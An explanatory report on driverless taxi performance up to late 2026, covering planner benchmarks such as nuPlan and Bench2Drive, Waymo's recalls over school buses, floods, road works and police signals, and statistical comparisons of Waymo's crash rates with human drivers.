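The simple network received only the centre line of its route and the car's own recent movements, so it could not detect other road users. It still predicted the human driver's path very well, because a car usually keeps moving much as it did a second earlier, but it drove badly when given control. The rule-based planner compared a few speeds and lane positions and picked the safest. It drove well, though it often chose a different path from the human driver's.

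#### Simulation with road users that react

The last row of the table shows what can go wrong with the third test. The recorded human drive was presumably competent, but it scores only 80 when other cars react, because the simulated cars don't behave as the real ones did and a recording cannot adjust to them. In nuPlan, the simulated cars follow a simple formula that keeps a set distance from the car in front. A planner can learn to drive well among such cars and still be unready for a driver who speeds up to stop it from merging.

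Since then, trained networks have caught up with hand-written rules. In 2025 a system called Diffusion Planner scored about 83 on the reactive test, and about 93 when a rule-based step checked its output.

Another benchmark, Bench2Drive, is harder because the software has to work from simulated sensor images rather than a list of objects. It has 220 short routes, each with a problem such as a car cutting in or an accident blocking the lane. In 2024 UniAD, a well-known research system, completed 16% of the routes without a serious fault. A year later SimLingo, from the British company Wayve and its academic partners, completed 67%.

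These scores measure research software, because the companies that run taxi services rarely submit their systems. The scores also leave out situations the simulation's designers did not think of. This matters because the failures that troubled regulators in 2025 and 2026 involved school buses, floods, traffic lights that were out, and police officers signaling with their arms.

### What went wrong in 2025 and 2026

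Nearly all the detailed records are about Waymo, because it does most of the driverless driving in the United States and has to explain its recalls to NHTSA. These recalls are usually software updates to cars that Waymo owns.

#### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus has finished. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped correctly but then drove on too early.

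NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the cause to the prediction step. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. In August it released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the update, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way. The rule about priority vehicles had been in place for some time but hadn't caused this problem before the predictions changed.

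Waymo's first known case was on 22 September. The company found the cause in October, updated its cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December recalled 3,067 vehicles. By then police had issued 12 citations for this behaviour, but no collisions had occurred.

The update did not end the problem. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, the car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

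Here the car sensed enough to ask the right question, but the remote worker gave the wrong answer. In his report, Senator Markey asks whether a slow connection or a worker without an American driving licence was to blame, since half of Waymo's remote workers are abroad. Neither seems likely. The worker was in Michigan, and the bus was standing still, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered. It is more worrying that the car accepted the answer, even though Waymo told Markey five weeks later that its system can reject a remote worker's suggestions. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, one of them right behind the Waymo.

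In an email to Waymo, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, cited a letter listing 19 violations in Austin and asked whether the company would keep its cars off the road while buses were running. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry is meant to determine whether the 2025 fix was adequate. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The fix may still have had an effect, because the period after it was several times longer than the period before it and the fleet had grown. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

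#### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, and the company suspended its service.

The cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Waymo has about 70 such workers on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If 420 cars request help at once and each answer takes 20 seconds, 70 workers need two minutes to answer them all, and by then the first cars may be at another dark junction.

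Remote help works well when cars run into problems one at a time, but in a citywide emergency they all need it at once. Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts so that they would act more decisively without requesting help.

#### Floods

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water and flagged it as possibly too deep to cross, slowed, but still drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could slow for such water on faster roads without stopping.

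The car detected the water and then made a bad decision, although Moravec's paradox would suggest that detecting it was the difficult part. Waymo's first remedy, for 3,791 vehicles, used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood while the company worked on a permanent fix. This made the operational design domain smaller but did not improve the decision itself.

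#### Road works

*Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time* (James, 2025) reported that Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Five months later, Waymo's cars started driving into road works.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past signs showing that a ramp was closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made some changes and resumed. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the road works, which was a sensing fault. At other times it gave more weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, which was a planning fault.

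Waymo's cars run the same software, so a situation that confuses one is likely to confuse the next one to arrive. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same strange mistake on the same day. Shared software also makes repairs quick. By 29 June, Waymo had updated the whole fleet to recognise road works better, give them a higher priority and slow down when in doubt. It had already returned to the freeways on 25 June.

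On 5 November three Waymos entered another active construction site, on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV barred the company's cars from all California freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson called the driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because it had happened repeatedly despite earlier fixes. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Waymo stressed that nobody had been hurt on Route 101, but it stopped driving on freeways in its other markets too.

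#### Police and emergency scenes

The second cause of the ban was an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where a Waymo appeared to try to get past police running a traffic break. In a traffic break, highway police drive in front of all the traffic on a freeway to slow it down. Another driver's video of the incident spread widely (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

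A few days after the ban became public, Waymo filed two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the company's entire driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

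Hand signals are difficult for driverless cars because they override traffic lights and other cues, and because people's gestures follow no exact standard. A car may have to wait for a person directing traffic even when the light is green and the lane is clear. California's 2026 rules partly avoid this difficulty by giving officials other ways to control the cars. Local emergency officials can send a company an electronic "do not enter" zone, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. These measures help at a large fire but are of little use to an officer who has just walked into a junction.

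### Where the cars ran in late 2026

Waymo has by far the largest American driverless ride service. In November 2026 it operated in 13 areas, according to CNN (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), though Newsweek counted 15 cities. Before the pause, Waymo offered freeway rides in five of those areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. In September it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, about 51,000 a day, which was a record according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars there are empty for nearly half of the miles they drive, because they also travel to pick people up and return to their depots. In August the state had allowed Waymo to offer rides in more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles, and to start in Sacramento and San Diego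 (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

Tesla's driverless service is newer and much smaller. It opened in Fort Worth on 2 November 2026, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) lists all seven as cities where Tesla's cars carry no safety staff. James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026) reports Tesla's announcement on 3 September that its fleet had driven more than a million miles unsupervised, up from 380,000 in late July. A year earlier, Waymo was covering that distance every three or four days. After so few miles, a clean record would still be weak evidence of how Tesla's cars handle unusual situations.

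Zoox uses a vehicle with no steering wheel. The company opened its service to the public around the Las Vegas Strip in September 2025 and in parts of San Francisco two months later. Baidu's Apollo Go is the main service outside the United States. It runs in Wuhan and other Chinese cities, and in late 2025 Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week.

These services run mainly on city streets that the companies have prepared for. Waymo's cars drive day and night and in ordinary rain and fog, but the company takes them off some roads when floods are likely. Tesla warned its first passengers in 2025 that bad weather could interrupt the service.

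#### How often people help

Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars request help, and all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey. Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on it. If each of its 70 workers helps one car at a time and is never idle, 3,000 cars can receive at most 70 hours of help an hour in total, or about 1.4 minutes each. If an average request takes ten seconds, the limit is about eight requests an hour per car. The true number is probably well below this, since the company needs spare workers for busy periods. If only half of the cars were on the road, the limit per car would double.

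The figure rules out the suspicion that people secretly drive Waymo's cars from an office, but it does not show that the cars could manage without human help. A car that needs ten seconds of help once a day drives itself nearly all the time, yet it would get stuck without that help.

#### Compared with a licensed driver

An ordinary licensed driver can handle many more places and situations than any of these systems. A person who passes a driving test in San Francisco may drive on almost any of the roughly four million miles of public road in the United States, including roads the person has never seen and nobody has mapped in detail. The same person can take the freeway to Los Angeles, follow a farmer's directions across a muddy field, and work out what a police officer's wave means without calling for help. In November 2026, no driverless taxi could make a trip that required all of this.

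Driverless cars compare better with people in the areas where the cars operate. They can drive there at any hour without getting tired or drunk, and Waymo's have 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). People also do many of the same things wrong, like the five drivers who passed the school bus in Austin. But a person who has to stop for road works on one freeway can drive on another without a software update.

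## Driverless crash rates compared with human drivers

The finding that Waymo's cars crash 68% less often than human drivers comes from comparing two crash rates. A crash rate is crashes divided by miles driven. A fleet with 6 crashes in 3 million miles has a rate of 2 per million miles. If human drivers in the same city have a rate of 4 per million, the fleet's rate is 50% lower. The comparison means little unless both rates cover the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road.

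### What a fair comparison has to match

A common mistake is to compare crashes per mile with crashed vehicles per mile. Police statistics often count crashes, whereas a company counts its own cars that crash. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, but each of them crashed after 100. A driverless car that hits somebody after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, yet it would look twice as bad next to a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Careful researchers therefore count crashed vehicles for both human drivers and driverless cars. Waymo gives the American rate for 2022 as 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles.

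A fair comparison also has to cover similar roads in the same cities, because city streets usually have more crashes per mile than freeways, and some cities have more than others. Waymo's driverless cars did not carry the public on freeways until late 2025, so the main comparisons leave out freeway driving by humans.

The hardest problem is that human drivers leave many crashes unreported. In the United States, the police receive no report of more than half of all crashes and roughly a third of those that injure someone. Driverless companies, by contrast, had to report almost any contact to the regulator NHTSA until June 2025, under a rule called the Standing General Order. One such report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

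Researchers can correct for this in two ways. They can raise the human figure to account for unreported crashes. If the police hear of only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, for example, dividing the police count by 0.68 gives an estimate of the true total. Or they can lower the driverless figure by leaving out crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes, while the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund, lowered the driverless figure.

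### The IIHS study of July 2026

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) describe the institute's method in *Rise of the machines*:

1. They started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents.
2. They excluded 239 incidents that did not happen on a public road, were not really crashes, or happened while a person was driving. Two more had no usable description, which left 736.
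3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. A crash in which an airbag went off always counted. One in which somebody complained of pain but then left usually did not. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases.
4. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

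The human crash data come from police records in the urban areas where Waymo operated. Human drivers there had about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo had 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance.

Some of that difference could be luck. A count of rare, independent events varies by about its square root, and twice the square root gives a rough 95% margin. The square root of 64 is 8, so the count could easily have been from 48 to 80, which is 61% to 76% below 203. Teoh and colleagues' exact calculation gives 60% to 75%.

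The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count matters much more than luck:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded. This is unlikely, because the federal data mention police involvement in only 16% of the crashes they rejected across all companies. If that share also holds for Waymo's driverless cars, adding those crashes would bring the count to about 113, still 44% below the human figure. The exact percentage depends on judgement about which crashes to count, but Waymo's cars very probably crashed less often than people in these places.

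#### Differences between the cities

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Waymo had two crashes in Austin, where human drivers would have had an expected 1.9, and these numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. In San Francisco it had 25 crashes, compared with about 38 expected for human drivers. With a rough margin of error, that is between 9% and 61% fewer.

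Outside Austin, the human crash rates differ between cities more than Waymo's do. Part of this difference may come from how the human rates were measured. Arizona drivers must report damage above $300, while the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000, so Phoenix's police records may include more minor crashes. The human rate for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, but Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, where the streets are denser and probably riskier. Waymo's true advantage may therefore be smaller than 76% in Phoenix and larger than 35% in San Francisco.

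The overall human rate also depends on where people drove. San Francisco, which has a low human crash rate, accounts for 12% of the human miles but 32% of Waymo's. Calculating expected crashes city by city corrects for this but hardly changes the result. The expected number falls from 203 to 192, which puts Waymo's rate 67% below the human rate.

#### Types of crash

Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, with a margin of error from 63% to 98%. That figure is based on only two Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 22. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, which is 40% less often than they hit cars driven by people, though the margin of error just includes no difference. These results show no sign that driverless cars brake so abruptly that they get hit from behind more often.

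Waymo's cars had side-on and angled crashes 61% less often than human drivers, single-vehicle crashes 85% less often, and crashes with injuries 81% less often. They had three crashes with cyclists, too few to support any conclusion. That rate was 19% above the human rate, with a margin of error from 62% lower to more than three times higher.

### Waymo's own figures

On 24 September 2026 Waymo published results for 271 million driverless miles, up to the end of June. They cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company's published percentages and differences imply roughly these counts:

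| Kind of crash | Expected from people | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. That estimate is the difference between 1,024 and 183, assuming each crash would have hurt at least one person, and it depends on the human baseline.

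Waymo's results have been steady. After about 170 million miles, it reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. In June 2026 it reported 94% and 82%. But each update includes all the earlier miles, so a recent worsening would show up slowly. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in 2026.

Waymo said the IIHS study validates its own earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The two studies agree closely on injuries, at 81% and 82% fewer than human drivers, but they use very different human crash rates for San Francisco. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas IIHS uses 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the IIHS rate only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap is presumably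 because Waymo uses the city instead of the wider region and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. The lower human rate reduces Waymo's advantage in San Francisco from 90% to 76%.

Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, so these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A driver can do much less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the car ahead. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

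### The insurance claims study

Insurance claims allow crash rates to be compared without relying on police reports. In 2024 Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, compared liability claims involving Waymo's cars with those involving human drivers. People make these claims when they hold a driver responsible for damage or injury, so they reflect blame more closely than crash counts do. The human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles.

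According to a statement quoted by Human Progress, Waymo had nine property damage claims in 25.3 million driverless miles, 88% fewer than the 78 expected for human drivers. It had two injury claims, both still open, which is 92% fewer than the expected 26. Because two claims are so few, the reduction in injury claims could range from about 72% to 99% from chance alone.

The study also addressed the complaint that Waymo's cars are newer than most, since modern cars can brake automatically and warn a driver who drifts out of the lane. Waymo (2024) reported 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims for its cars than for human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Newer cars have fewer claims than average, but this explains only a little of Waymo's advantage.

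### Why deaths are harder to compare

Deaths matter most, but they are rare. Americans have about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse. If a fleet has a death rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−r × n)

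At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have a 5% chance of covering about 275 million miles without a death (−ln 0.05 / 0.0000000109). A fleet that does so is therefore probably no deadlier than human drivers. The distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 435 million miles if there is one death and 578 million if there are two.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) states that 6.1 million miles were too few to draw conclusions about severe crashes. Waymo must have passed 275 million driverless miles in July 2026, and by then its cars had been in fatal crashes. The company still does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage insufficient.

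#### The fatal crashes

News reports describe at least three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A speeding Tesla ran into stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, according to the website Humanoid Liability. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver.
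- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** An empty Waymo was slowing to turn right when a motorcyclist hit its rear corner and fell, according to the company's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Another car then struck the rider and drove off, as Boing Boing (2025) reported.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** A car hit a pedestrian and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Waymo had already slowed from 24 to about 5 mph, and police said nobody was at fault, Alvarez (2026) writes in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

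Waymo's comparison includes any crash in which something touched the Waymo, regardless of who caused it, and classifies the crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence. In Los Angeles in July 2026, a car hit a pedestrian, swerved across the road and then hit a Waymo. The crash left a woman critically injured, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). It would count as a serious-injury crash for Waymo under this rule. The human figures follow the same rule, so removing blameless crashes from only one side would distort the result.

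Waymo's city figures imply that one of its three serious crashes up to June 2026 happened around Phoenix and two in the Bay Area, so the total probably includes both deaths from 2025. Dallas is not one of the five areas in the comparison.

The rate of 1.09 is also wrong for this way of counting, because a fatal collision between two cars counts once for each car. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have had about six in its 271 million miles. It has two known cases, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. If the news reports have missed one case, the total would be three, and such a fleet would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The record on deaths is therefore encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence of safety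 than the record on injuries.

Waymo also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, putting it in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, which is not very surprising, since alcohol cannot impair software. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes.

### Objections to the comparison

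Much of the evidence comes from Waymo, which supplies the mileage and writes the crash descriptions. Nearly all the descriptions in the IIHS study had parts blacked out. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, shows how a company's wording can mislead. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle hit the other, based on crash descriptions from all the companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way.

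Waymo replies that the law requires it to report these crashes, that NHTSA can investigate omissions, and that anyone can download its data. This does not rule out errors, and Cruise once failed to report a crash fully. But hiding many injury crashes would be difficult, because injured people, police and insurers would know about them. Jang's results also support the IIHS finding on rear-end crashes. Using the recorded points of contact instead of the descriptions, Jang found that driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that someone hit them from behind, compared with a one-to-one ratio for human drivers.

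Another objection is that Waymo drives on easier roads. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow streets tend to be milder, and the IIHS did not adjust for this. Waymo's own analysis partly adjusts for it by comparing its cars with human drivers in the same small areas of each city, but it does not account for the time of day. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes it as unexpected that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, but a taxi service may do more of its driving at night. Crash rates are generally higher then, so ignoring the time of day probably makes Waymo look worse than it should.

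The choice of the average driver as the baseline is harder to settle. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues think it is legitimate to compare the cars either with how people actually drive or with how well they could drive. Waymo says a comparison with the average shows the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The average is the right baseline for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, provided the cars replace average driving. It is less useful to a careful person choosing between driving home and calling a Waymo, but that person would still have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver to match the rate in the IIHS study.

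Empty cars make the injury figures look better, because nobody inside can get hurt. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang compared the share of crashes that injured someone, using driverless crashes above a certain severity:

| Vehicles | Share of crashes with an injury |
|---|---|
| Human-driven | 66% |
| All driverless | 28% |
| Driverless with passengers | 44% |

The gap with human-driven vehicles falls from about 38 percentage points to 22 when the driverless cars have passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of it. But empty cars cannot explain why there are fewer crashes. Waymo's crashes in which an airbag deploys are also down by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

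Empty driving also reduces the safety benefit. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, taking a passenger five miles requires ten miles of driving. An injury rate 82% lower per mile driven is then only 64% lower per mile of passenger travel, compared with a private car that is never empty. The benefit would shrink further if people took a Waymo instead of the bus.

Citywide totals of traffic injuries and deaths could not show whether Waymos have made streets safer or more dangerous. Streetsblog NYC (2026) points out that cities with Waymos have not become safer. San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, a rise of 0.4% (the article says 2.6%). In Phoenix, pedestrian deaths rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. But in 2023 Waymo drove 6.5 million driverless miles in the Phoenix area, while people drove about 24 billion off the freeways, so the city's figures would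 have looked the same even if Waymo's cars had never crashed.

More basically, crash rates leave out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody, such as passing a school bus while children are boarding.

### Cruise, Zoox, Tesla and other operators

Driverless crash rates in San Francisco differed by company, so Waymo's record is not evidence about driverless cars in general. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human benchmark over about a million driverless miles, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often over about three-quarters of a million. Both distances are short, but the two companies drove in the same city under similar rules.

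For most other operators, nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. The IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all the rest combined, but could not turn those counts into rates. Zoox's 10 crashes might reflect careful driving or very little driving, and the federal records do not list any of the 10 as driverless.

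Crash reports also differ between companies. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only "none" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Counts of "tow-away" crashes also make the companies' crashes look worse than they were, because companies tow a car that cannot resume driving itself even when the damage is slight. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was.

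Jang compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate, so the comparison doesn't need mileage. Across all the companies, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share than they do for human drivers. With the largest operator excluded, driverless cars still rear-ended another vehicle only about once for every seven times they were rear-ended, though the margin of error is wide. But the mix doesn't show how often the cars crash, since a fleet that crashed ten times as often as people could have the same mix as Waymo's.

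Tesla's figures are hard to use for a different reason. Owners supervise the software in their private cars, so their crash rate measures the person and the software together. An owner who brakes in time prevents a crash the software would have caused. Only Tesla's taxis without safety staff are comparable with Waymo's, and they had driven just over a million miles by September 2026.

At the human rates in the IIHS study, drivers would have four police-reportable crashes and 1.5 injury crashes per million miles. If Tesla's taxis had only one police-reportable crash in that distance, a fleet with human crash rates would still match or beat that record by chance about 9% of the time. Such a fleet would have no injury crashes about 22% of the time. A proper comparison would also require the miles driven in each city, since human crash rates vary so much between cities.

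Since the federal rules changed in June 2025, companies no longer have to report many of the smallest crashes. This brings the reports closer to police records, but it also makes a service that started later appear to have fewer crashes than an older one with the same safety record. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring every company to report its miles each month, by place and by whether a person was supervising.
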